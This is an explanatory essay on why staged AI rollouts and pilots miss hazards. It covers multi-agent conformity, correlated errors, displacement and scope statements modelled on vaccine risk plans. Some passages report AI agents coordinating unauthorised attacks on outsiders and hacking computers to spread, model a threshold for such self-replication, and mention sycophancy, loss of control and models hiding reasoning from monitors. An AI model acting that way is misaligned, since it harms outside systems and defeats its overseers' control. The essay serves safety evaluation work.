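*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which pairs of agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match. With no earlier rounds to go on, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay". Groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay" instead, so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

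This is fairly good news for staging, because a developer could enlarge the group until the results stop changing. But the larger simulations used choice probabilities recorded from the models, and all the agents in a group were identical. Results may not stabilize as cleanly with real agents that have different tools and instructions.

The effects of interaction can also outlast their cause. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, agents saw one another's opinions and then chose between two positions. The chance of choosing the first was close to

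*P*(*m*) = ½(tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1)

where *m* runs from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first), *β* measures conformity and *h* measures the agent's own bias. If *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time in an evenly split group, but only 4% of the time when 95% of the group holds the second. A group that starts out evenly split will drift towards the first opinion, while one that starts near the second can stay there.

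De Marzo and colleagues then added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. On a question about gender and biological sex, the group switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the 35 agents. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, a group returned to its original view even after the researchers added 225 such agents and then removed them. They estimate that groups could get stuck this way on about 60% of the tested opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

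These agents had no evidence except one another's opinions, and the newcomers were a majority, 35 of 50. But the experiment does show one way a rollback can fail. If a new version of the assistant changes what a group of agents agrees on, restoring the old version may not undo the change.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider a more dangerous possibility, in which agents break into computers and use them to run more agents. They cite an incident in which agents used a message board inside OpenAI's systems to share vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outsiders. In their model, a population of *N* agents changes in each period by

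*N* × (*κp*(*N*) − *μ*)

where *p*(*N*) is the chance that a joint attempt to add agents succeeds, *κ* is the number of agents it then adds per existing agent, and *μ* is the share of agents lost in the period. If *κ* is 0.5 and *μ* is 0.1, the population grows only when *p*(*N*) is above 20%. Suppose 1,000 agents succeed 10% of the time. They shrink by 5% per period. If a much larger population of the same agents succeeds 30% of the time, it grows by 5% per period. A test with 1,000 agents would see them die out and could suggest that the larger population was safe.

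Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim it makes precise predictions. It assumes, for example, that defenders remove the same share of agents however many there are, although a large population may be easier to notice.

Ordinary commercial agents can interfere with one another too. In the simulated markets of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI buying agents tended to favour the first proposal they received. Sellers can ignore this bias if few buyers use such agents, but if most do, sellers may earn more by answering quickly than by offering a good price.

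### The same mistake everywhere

As a system spreads, the harm it does can grow even if its failure rate stays the same, because the failures all fall on the same people. Suppose five employers each use an AI model that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the models' errors are independent, one in 100,000 qualified people who apply to all five employers will be rejected by all of them. If the employers use the same model and it judges each person the same way every time, one in ten will be. A pilot at one employer would find a 10% error rate in both cases.

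Using different models may help less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It also cites earlier work showing that employers can be worse off when many of them rely on the same model. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of exclusion from the whole job market.

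A developer can look for this hazard without a large stage by sending the same 10,000 applications to its own model and its rivals' models, then counting the qualified people whom every model rejects. The developer can't learn from this count which employers will buy which model, but it can calculate the result for several assumed market shares.

Failures can also happen at the same time. A hospital that loses its assistant for an afternoon can send patients to another hospital, but there may be nowhere to send them if every hospital in the region uses the same assistant.

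### An office that can't keep up

Imagine a benefits office that receives 900 appeals a week and can decide 1,000. People who use an AI assistant file twice as many appeals, because it lets them write one in five minutes.

When 1% of claimants use the assistant, the office gets 909 appeals a week, and at 10% it gets 990. The office can handle 1,000 a week, so nobody waits in either case. At 20% it gets 1,080, and a backlog grows by 80 a week. When everyone uses the assistant, the backlog grows by 800 a week, and after ten weeks the office has eight weeks of work waiting.

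A canary that compared users with non-users would miss this even at a 50% rollout, because both groups wait in the same queue. The developer would have to compare this office with another whose claimants don't have the assistant. The same could happen inside a software company, where a few programmers with a coding agent might give their reviewers little extra work, but a hundred could give them more than they can handle.

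### Jobs gained at other people's expense

Economists have measured this kind of interference in a real job market. In 2007 France began testing a programme in which private agencies gave intensive help to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the programme added jobs or only helped some people get jobs that others would have had.

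The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned each market a different share of eligible job-seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose who got the offers in each market. The table shows the results after eight months for people who hadn't reported having a job at the start.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a stable job |
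|---|---|
| People offered help, against others in the same markets | +2.5 percentage points |
| People not offered help in those markets, against people in untouched markets | −2.1 points |
| People offered help, against people in untouched markets | +0.4 points, which could easily be chance |

An ordinary experiment would have compared only people within the same markets, and the programme would have looked like a success, with 57 long-term jobs gained for every 1,000 people who took part. Crépon and colleagues estimate that 36 of those 1,000 found long-term jobs because of the programme, while 48 of about 2,300 others missed out on one because of it. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the programme destroyed jobs overall, but the researchers did not find a net gain either.

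Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, reports that in the most competitive markets, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than people in untouched markets. A developer that tests a job-search assistant during a boom could therefore miss most of the harm the assistant would do in a recession.

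The experiment gave weaker evidence on how displacement grows with the share of people treated. The 2.1-point loss was only weakly significant, and it didn't clearly increase from the 25% markets to the 75% markets. One reason is that eligible graduates made up, on average, only 19% of the young job-seekers they competed with. Raising the share of graduates offered help from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share of all these job-seekers offered help by only 9.5 points, and about a third of those offered help took it. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it varied access among its own customers while most of their competitors used something else.

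### Releasing to whole communities

The French design is an example of what Baird and colleagues call *randomised saturation*. The researcher randomly assigns each group a share of people to treat, and then randomly chooses the people within it. The overall effect on a group is

total effect = *p* × effect on treated people + (1 − *p*) × effect on untreated people

with both effects measured against untouched groups. In the invented job market with half of the applicants using the assistant, this is 0.5 × 6.7 − 0.5 × 6.7, or zero.

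In the simplest version, which uses only shares of 0% and 100%, the developer opens the assistant to everybody in some towns or firms and nobody in others. This shows the overall effect but can't separate what people gain from their own use from what they lose through other people's. Intermediate shares make that separation possible and also show whether harm rises steadily or suddenly. To measure how the effects change between two shares, Baird and colleagues recommend a pair equally far from 50%. The best pair is about 15% and 85% if outcomes within a group are uncorrelated, and further apart if they are correlated.

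These designs need many groups. Suppose the imaginary developer uses its 20,000 pilot places to cover 20 whole towns with 1,000 users each, and compares them with 20 similar untouched towns. It measures an outcome that 20% of people normally have, such as finding a new job within a year. People in the same town share employers and local events, so their outcomes have a correlation of perhaps 0.01. As with repeated conversations from one user, this correlation inflates the variance, here by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11.

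With a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the pilot could detect a change of about 4 percentage points. If the outcomes were independent, it could detect 1.2 points. To detect 2 points, roughly the size of the displacement in France, the developer would need about 75 towns with the assistant and 75 without. Varying the share between towns reduces precision further, because it spreads the same towns over more comparisons.

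The effect must also stay within each group. Baird and colleagues assume that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Crépon and colleagues could defend this assumption because only 17% of eligible young people who found work had to move for it, and they note that any spillover between areas would make displacement look smaller than it was. A city is probably a good group for studying traffic, and a firm for studying code review. But a freelance translator competes with people everywhere, so releasing an assistant in one town would reveal little about how it affects translators' pay.

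Staggered starts make such experiments easier for a company to accept, since everyone gets the product eventually. The developer could choose 40 towns and open the assistant in ten of them, picked at random, every three months. The last ten would go without it for nine months, and each new start would repeat the comparison under slightly different conditions. But the group still waiting shrinks at every step, and if a harm takes a year to develop, no towns without the assistant will be left for comparison when it appears.

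### Harms that take months

Dependence and loss of skill can develop in a single user without any interference between users, but a short stage misses them however many people it includes. Suppose dependence on the assistant never develops in the first three months, and then develops each month in 0.5% of the users who are not yet dependent. A four-week pilot will find no cases. By the end of a year, about 4.4% of users will be dependent, or 4.4 million of the 100 million. Following 1,000 people for that year would probably reveal about 44 cases.

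Loss of skill is harder to see because the assistant's help can mask it. A nurse who lets the assistant calculate every dose may make fewer mistakes than before while becoming worse at spotting a wrong one. The number of bad outcomes would fall until the assistant failed. To measure the loss, the developer would have to test nurses without the assistant, at the start and every few months afterwards, and compare their scores with those of nurses randomly assigned to work without it.

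In France, Crépon and colleagues surveyed people 8, 12, 16 and 20 months after the offer of help. Those offered help had an advantage at eight months, but it had disappeared by the twelfth month. Benefits can fade over time just as harms can build up, so a developer that stops measuring early may misjudge both.

Cohorts followed for a long time lose members. If 5% of users leave each month, 54% remain after a year, and the people the assistant served worst may have left first. The developer should keep surveying those who leave, and compare everyone who originally got access with everyone who didn't, whether or not they still use the product.

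Fast product cycles are a bigger obstacle. Someone who joined a year-long study of ChatGPT in August 2025 would have used at least four models by the following March. The developer could keep a small cohort on one version, but those users would miss safety repairs and might leave for a better product. It would be more practical to study access to the product, whichever model is behind it. That could show whether a year with the assistant weakens nurses' skills, though not whether the latest model is worse than the one before. The results would come too late for the first model, but they could still influence the design of later ones.

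People without access may also use a rival product. If the assistant raises the rate of some harm by 5 points, but 60% of the comparison group uses a rival with the same effect, the measured difference will be only 2 points. The developer would need about six times as many people to detect that difference as to detect the full 5 points.

### What stays out of reach

Some effects reach everyone, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. If assistants change what most people read online, even people who have never used one will read the changed material. The developer can compare conditions before and after a worldwide launch, but rivals' launches, elections and recessions will also have changed them. Even a good staggered rollout would help little with an effect that reaches every country within a day.

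Developers depend heavily on noticing such effects after launch. One company may see only a few cases of a failure that is happening across an industry, so there is good reason to pool reports. Between 70% and 91% of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that sharing reports of incidents, near-misses and security threats would reduce the risk.

Developers also have to extrapolate to estimate a threshold that lies above the largest stage. Crawley and Tanaka propose releasing gradually larger populations of agents in controlled environments, measuring how their ability to hack grows, and estimating the size at which they would start to spread. In their model, each tenfold increase in agents cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion. Suppose 1,000 agents succeed 10% of the time and the threshold is a 20% success rate. If each tenfold increase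 cuts the chance of failure by 4%, the population reaches the threshold at about 770,000 agents. If it cuts the chance by 6%, the population reaches it at about 80,000. A developer could easily confuse 4% with 6% in a small test. Crawley and Tanaka also want a new estimate for every model generation, because more capable agents may reach the threshold in smaller numbers.

Waiting times at the benefits office would give even less warning. They are the same when 1% of claimants use the assistant as when 10% do, so a line through those two points would predict no delay at any scale. The developer would do better to ask the office how many appeals it can handle.

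Single irreversible events are the hardest to study because a stage can estimate how often something happens only if it can happen repeatedly. Nobody would repeat a permanent loss of control over AI agents to measure its rate. Ziosi and colleagues note that the lack of relevant historical data makes this risk hard to measure. Experts may have to estimate rare and severe risks instead, but researchers have done little work on how far to trust such estimates for advanced AI.

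An isolated network lets a developer see what a large group of agents can do without letting them reach anyone else's computers. But it leaves out the real internet's defenders, its millions of badly protected machines and the people who might help the agents, all of which affect how far the agents would spread.

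## How should a stage state what it cannot show?

Suppose the imaginary developer announces that 20,000 people used its assistant for four weeks without a serious incident. The announcement could describe a pilot in which clinicians followed 2,000 people in crisis, or one in which volunteers mostly asked for recipes and nobody read the conversations. Readers can't tell how much it should reassure them unless they know which hazards the pilot could have revealed. Neither pilot could have revealed dependence that takes a year to develop, so finding none is no evidence about whether it will develop.

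A developer can state a stage's limits in a *scope statement*, a written list of the hazards about which the stage can provide evidence, only partial evidence, or none. The developer should write it before the stage begins, while nobody yet knows which results will need explaining. Drug companies, carmakers and safety engineers already write documents that serve parts of this purpose.

### Missing information about a vaccine

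A company that applies to sell a medicine in the European Union must submit a risk-management plan. The plan covers the medicine's known safety profile and the studies that will add to it, according to *Risk management plans*, a guidance page from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The plan also lists *missing information*, which EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines as gaps in knowledge about safety or about particular groups of patients that could be clinically significant.

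BioNTech signed off the *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine Risk Management Plan* (2020), its first for Comirnaty, on the day the European Commission authorised the vaccine. Nearly 22,000 people had received the vaccine in trials. BioNTech warned that trials of this size were unlikely to detect reactions that are very rare or take a long time to appear. It listed six gaps in the evidence and proposed 11 studies, most of them with due dates.

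| Missing information in December 2020 | Reason for the gap | One study meant to help fill it | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and breastfeeding | The main trial excluded these women | Trial in healthy pregnant women | April 2023 |
| Weakened immune systems | The main trial excluded these people | Trial of their immune responses | December 2022 |
| Frail people with other illnesses | The main trial admitted only people whose illness was stable | Trial in high-risk adults | December 2022 |
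| Autoimmune or inflammatory disorders | Little data | Trial in adults with rheumatoid arthritis | December 2021 (interim) |
| Interaction with other vaccines | No studies | Trial alongside a flu vaccine | December 2022 |
| Long-term safety | Only about half the participants had two months of data after their second dose | Two years of follow-up in the main trial | August 2023 |

BioNTech also had to state, for each group it excluded from the trial, whether the exclusion left a gap in the evidence and why. It counted the exclusion of pregnant women as a gap because nobody knew how the vaccine might affect an embryo. It didn't count the exclusion of people with recent suicidal thoughts, because it expected the vaccine to be as safe for them as for anyone else. Readers can check and dispute reasons like these. If the assistant's developer excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts, it could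 hardly say that it expected the assistant to be as safe for them as for anyone else.

One of the follow-up studies looked for 37 kinds of medical event in five European countries, with separate analyses for pregnant, frail and immunocompromised people. EMA's *Type II variation assessment report* (2026) concludes that the vaccine was not associated with most of the events. The analysis prompted by the gap about pregnancy found slightly more preterm births and restricted foetal growth among vaccinated women. EMA thinks other differences between the women most likely explain this, but it asked the company to discuss any new findings in its next safety report.

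### Conditions for an automated car

Makers of automated vehicles define an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work, which can include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. In 2023, for example, California let Mercedes-Benz offer a system that drove without active human control, but only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour. Good results under those conditions are no evidence of how the system would drive on a city street at night, but Mercedes-Benz didn't need such evidence because it wasn't offering the system there.

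The assistant's developer could also set conditions, such as adults only, English only, no payment tool and one named model version. The pilot's results would then need to transfer only within those conditions.

This works less well for an assistant than for a car, which can measure its speed and find itself on a map. An assistant often can't tell whether a user is 15 or in crisis. Ziosi and colleagues add that the most advanced systems' capabilities depend on prompting, context and connected tools, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A condition limits a hazard only if the developer can enforce it. Leaving out the payment tool prevents payments, but banning teenagers in the terms of service won't keep them away. If the developer can't enforce a condition, the scope statement should treat people who don't meet it as part of full deployment.

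### Writing down doubts

In a safety case, a *defeater* (a term borrowed from philosophy) is a reason to doubt part of the argument. Suppose the developer claims that the assistant recommends a fatal dose in fewer than 4 conversations per million, because an AI grader found no cases in 800,000 pilot conversations. One defeater is that the grader may have missed some cases, which weakens the evidence. Another is that the pilot may have left out the people who ask the riskiest questions, so the claim may not follow from the evidence. A third would contradict the claim itself, for example if a later canary release produced six fatal recommendations in 200,000 conversations.

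The developer records each defeater and its response. To answer the first, it might test the grader on known failures and find that the grader catches only half. The claimed failure rate then has to rise from 4 per million to about 8. If the developer can't answer a defeater, the record lists it as an open doubt, and whoever approves the launch has to accept it explicitly. Without such a record, the only person who knows about the doubt may be an engineer who wasn't at the launch meeting.

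Defeaters can also be events that haven't happened yet. The developer may be satisfied with its evidence today but know that retraining the model would undermine it. By writing this down in advance, the developer commits to re-examining the evidence if it retrains the model.

### A scope statement for the assistant

The statement should name each hazard and say whether the stage could expose it, whether monitoring would detect it, the smallest rate the stage could detect, what must be true for the result to transfer, what other evidence the developer is relying on, and what would prompt a reassessment. The first two points need separate answers because a fault can occur during a stage without anyone measuring it, as sycophancy did in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

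In the table, people in crisis make up 10% of the pilot and ordinary users 75%. An AI grader reads every conversation. The smallest detectable rate is the rate at which the pilot would have a 95% chance of catching at least one case, assuming conversations are independent.

| | Invented sources in ordinary answers | Dangerous advice to people in crisis | Skilled fraud | Dependence after a year | Benefits offices flooded with appeals |
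|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the stage expose it? | Yes | Partly: only among people well enough to consent | Hardly: about two determined attackers, who may wait | No: four weeks is too short | No: too few users in any one area |
| Would monitoring notice it? | The grader catches 90% of cases | The grader catches half | Only if an account review flags it | No: this needs surveys | No: the delays happen outside the product |
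| Smallest detectable rate | 1 in 180,000 conversations | 1 in 13,000 conversations | None | None | None |
| Assumptions for transfer | Same model, similar questions | The same, and people too distressed to join get equally good answers | Real attackers are no better or more patient than the red team | No transfer claimed | No transfer claimed |
| Other evidence relied on | Replay of a million old conversations | Clinicians' tests on difficult conversations | 30 red-teamers failed in a week each, so up to about 10% of similar attackers might succeed | None until a study of 1,000 users reports | Offices' figures for how many appeals they can decide |
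| What would reopen the question? | Retraining, or a rollback in the canary release | One confirmed case | A published jailbreak, or a new tool | Survey results after 3, 6 and 12 months | A tenth of claimants in any area using the assistant |

The clean pilot is useful evidence only about the first two hazards, and many of those failures could still occur at full deployment. At the smallest rates the pilot could detect, there would be about 5,000 conversations a week with invented sources and 1,500 with dangerous advice to people in crisis. The developer is relying on evidence from outside the pilot for fraud and appeals, and it has no evidence yet about dependence. It might reasonably launch anyway, but it shouldn't present the pilot as evidence that users won't become dependent.

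Writing the statement early can also improve the pilot. If people in crisis made up only 2% of the cohort, as they do at full deployment, the maximum in the second column would be 7,500 failures a week instead of 1,500. A developer that sees this figure before recruiting can still find more of these users or improve the grader.

The launch announcement could then be more informative without being much longer. It might say that the pilot found no dangerous advice to people in crisis but can't rule out a rate below 1 in 13,000 of their conversations, and that it didn't test for fraud, dependence or effects on public services.

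### What developers disclose now

Some developers already publish some of what their tests cannot show. OpenAI discloses that its replays cannot measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It also discloses that detecting some kinds of misbehaviour depends on reading the model's reasoning, so detection could stop working if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. It warns that past conversations may be a poor guide after a major product change or a world event. OpenAI therefore still considers red teaming and targeted tests for rare failures necessary.

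This covers detectable rates, monitoring, assumptions and other evidence, and it discloses more than a general warning that tests have limits. But it describes only one of the many methods that a launch decision combines. Someone who wants to know what evidence OpenAI had about dependence when it released a particular model would have to work it out from that model's system card. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use such documents unevenly, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

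The EU's AI Act goes further for the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce *systemic risks* (roughly, the risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A code of practice describes how to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes that the code is voluntary, but CSET reports that regulators will assume that companies following it comply with the law.

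Under the code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The July 2025 text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires the developer to justify accepting the remaining risks and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is close to the last row of the table, but it covers only systemic risks, so it may not apply to a fault like invented sources. The public may also see little of the report, since the code calls for a published summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. EMA also used to publish only summaries of risk management plans for drugs, but Citeline's *EMA To Up Transparency On Drug Safety By Publishing Risk Management Plans* reports that it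 decided to publish the full plans for new medicines.

The code's other main disclosure duty applies after a serious incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers must track, document, report and correct such incidents throughout a model's life. BCLP lists reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

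Developers can report only the incidents they learn about. A regulator that receives no reports about a model can't tell whether the model is safe or the developer's monitoring is poor. If the regulator also had the developer's answers to "would monitoring notice it?", it could at least see where an absence of reports is very weak evidence of safety.

### Hazards nobody thought to list

A list of what a stage cannot show may omit the most worrying hazards because nobody has imagined them. Comirnaty's first risk management plan, in 2020, didn't name myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among its safety concerns, so a reader who took that list as complete would have been misled. EMA's safety committee was discussing myocarditis by July 2021. The April 2026 *Comirnaty (COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine) Risk Management Plan* lists it and the related condition pericarditis as the only important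 identified risks.

BioNTech had two protections besides the list. Its general warning about very rare reactions applied to myocarditis, and it had planned to search incoming reports every week for reactions of any kind. A scope statement needs a similar safeguard, and the simplest is a rule that any unlisted hazard counts as untested. Forgetting a hazard then doesn't make the product look safer, because the developer can't cite a clean pilot as evidence about a hazard that has no column in the table.

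OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it launched the GPT-4o update, so the rule would have classed sycophancy as untested, however well the update did in A/B tests. OpenAI then couldn't have used those results to settle the testers' doubts, although the rule wouldn't have revealed the sycophancy itself.

The rule is slightly too strict, because a pilot does provide some evidence about unlisted faults. If the assistant insulted one user in ten, somebody would complain. The developer can record this evidence by adding a column for "anything else that users would report". Suppose one affected user in 100 complains. A fault affecting at least 1.5% of a 20,000-person pilot would then probably produce at least one complaint. A less common fault could go unreported and still affect nearly 1.5 million people at full deployment.

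### Will it turn into boilerplate?

Companies may also copy the same cautious sentences from one statement to the next, and Comirnaty's plan shows signs of this. The company had shipped about 5 billion doses by June 2025, but the April 2026 plan still lists five of the original six gaps. Some of these gaps may be real, since four studies were still under way. However, the plan still includes the expectation of "very limited intentional vaccination of pregnant women" at first, alongside a statement that many pregnant women chose to be vaccinated during the pandemic. A reader can't easily tell which gaps are still serious and which the company just hasn't removed.

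Numbers and dates are harder to copy without anyone noticing. "Testing may not reveal rare harms" can be reused anywhere because it is true of every product, but "1 in 13,000 conversations" becomes wrong as soon as the cohort or the grader changes. Dates also let outsiders check whether a company did what it promised. Under the 2020 plan, the final report of the large European study was due in January 2024, and the company submitted it 20 months late, in September 2025.

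The developer, or an outside reviewer, can also check old statements against what happened after launch. Suppose a statement claimed that the pilot would catch dangerous advice occurring once in 13,000 conversations. If users later find a fault that was already occurring once in 2,000 conversations during the pilot, the claim about monitoring was probably wrong. A developer that keeps making such mistakes should widen the margins in its next statement. Each entry also needs a condition for removing it. Otherwise the list will only grow, and a reader may not find the five entries that matter among 200.

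### Launching with gaps

The most serious objection is that a developer can fill in the whole table honestly and still release the product. Regulators authorised Comirnaty with six gaps on the list. Waiting would have done harm too, because people were dying of Covid-19, and the main trial had recorded nine severe cases in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group. A scope statement shouldn't automatically block a launch, since every launch has gaps in its evidence.

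Drugs and AI differ in who decides that the gaps are acceptable. EMA explains that the EU says "missing information" instead of "important missing information" to make clear that it can't authorise a medicine with unacceptable gaps in knowledge. A regulator with the power to refuse has therefore accepted every gap in an authorised medicine's plan. An AI developer usually makes this judgement about its own product, while its competitors are launching theirs.

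A developer can give the statement practical effect by deciding in advance what each gap in the evidence will restrict. In its plan, BioNTech advised considering the vaccine in pregnancy only when the potential benefits outweighed the potential risks. The assistant's developer could withhold the payment tool until a red team has tested it, or stop adding users in an area once a tenth of its benefit claimants use the assistant. It could also record who accepted each remaining gap and when that person must review the decision.

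If the assistant later turned out to make people dependent, a court or regulator could use such a record to show that the developer knew it had no evidence, so a company's lawyers may advise against writing it. Voluntary statements are therefore likely to be vaguest about the hazards that could cost the company most, unless a regulator or a large customer insists on the numbers.
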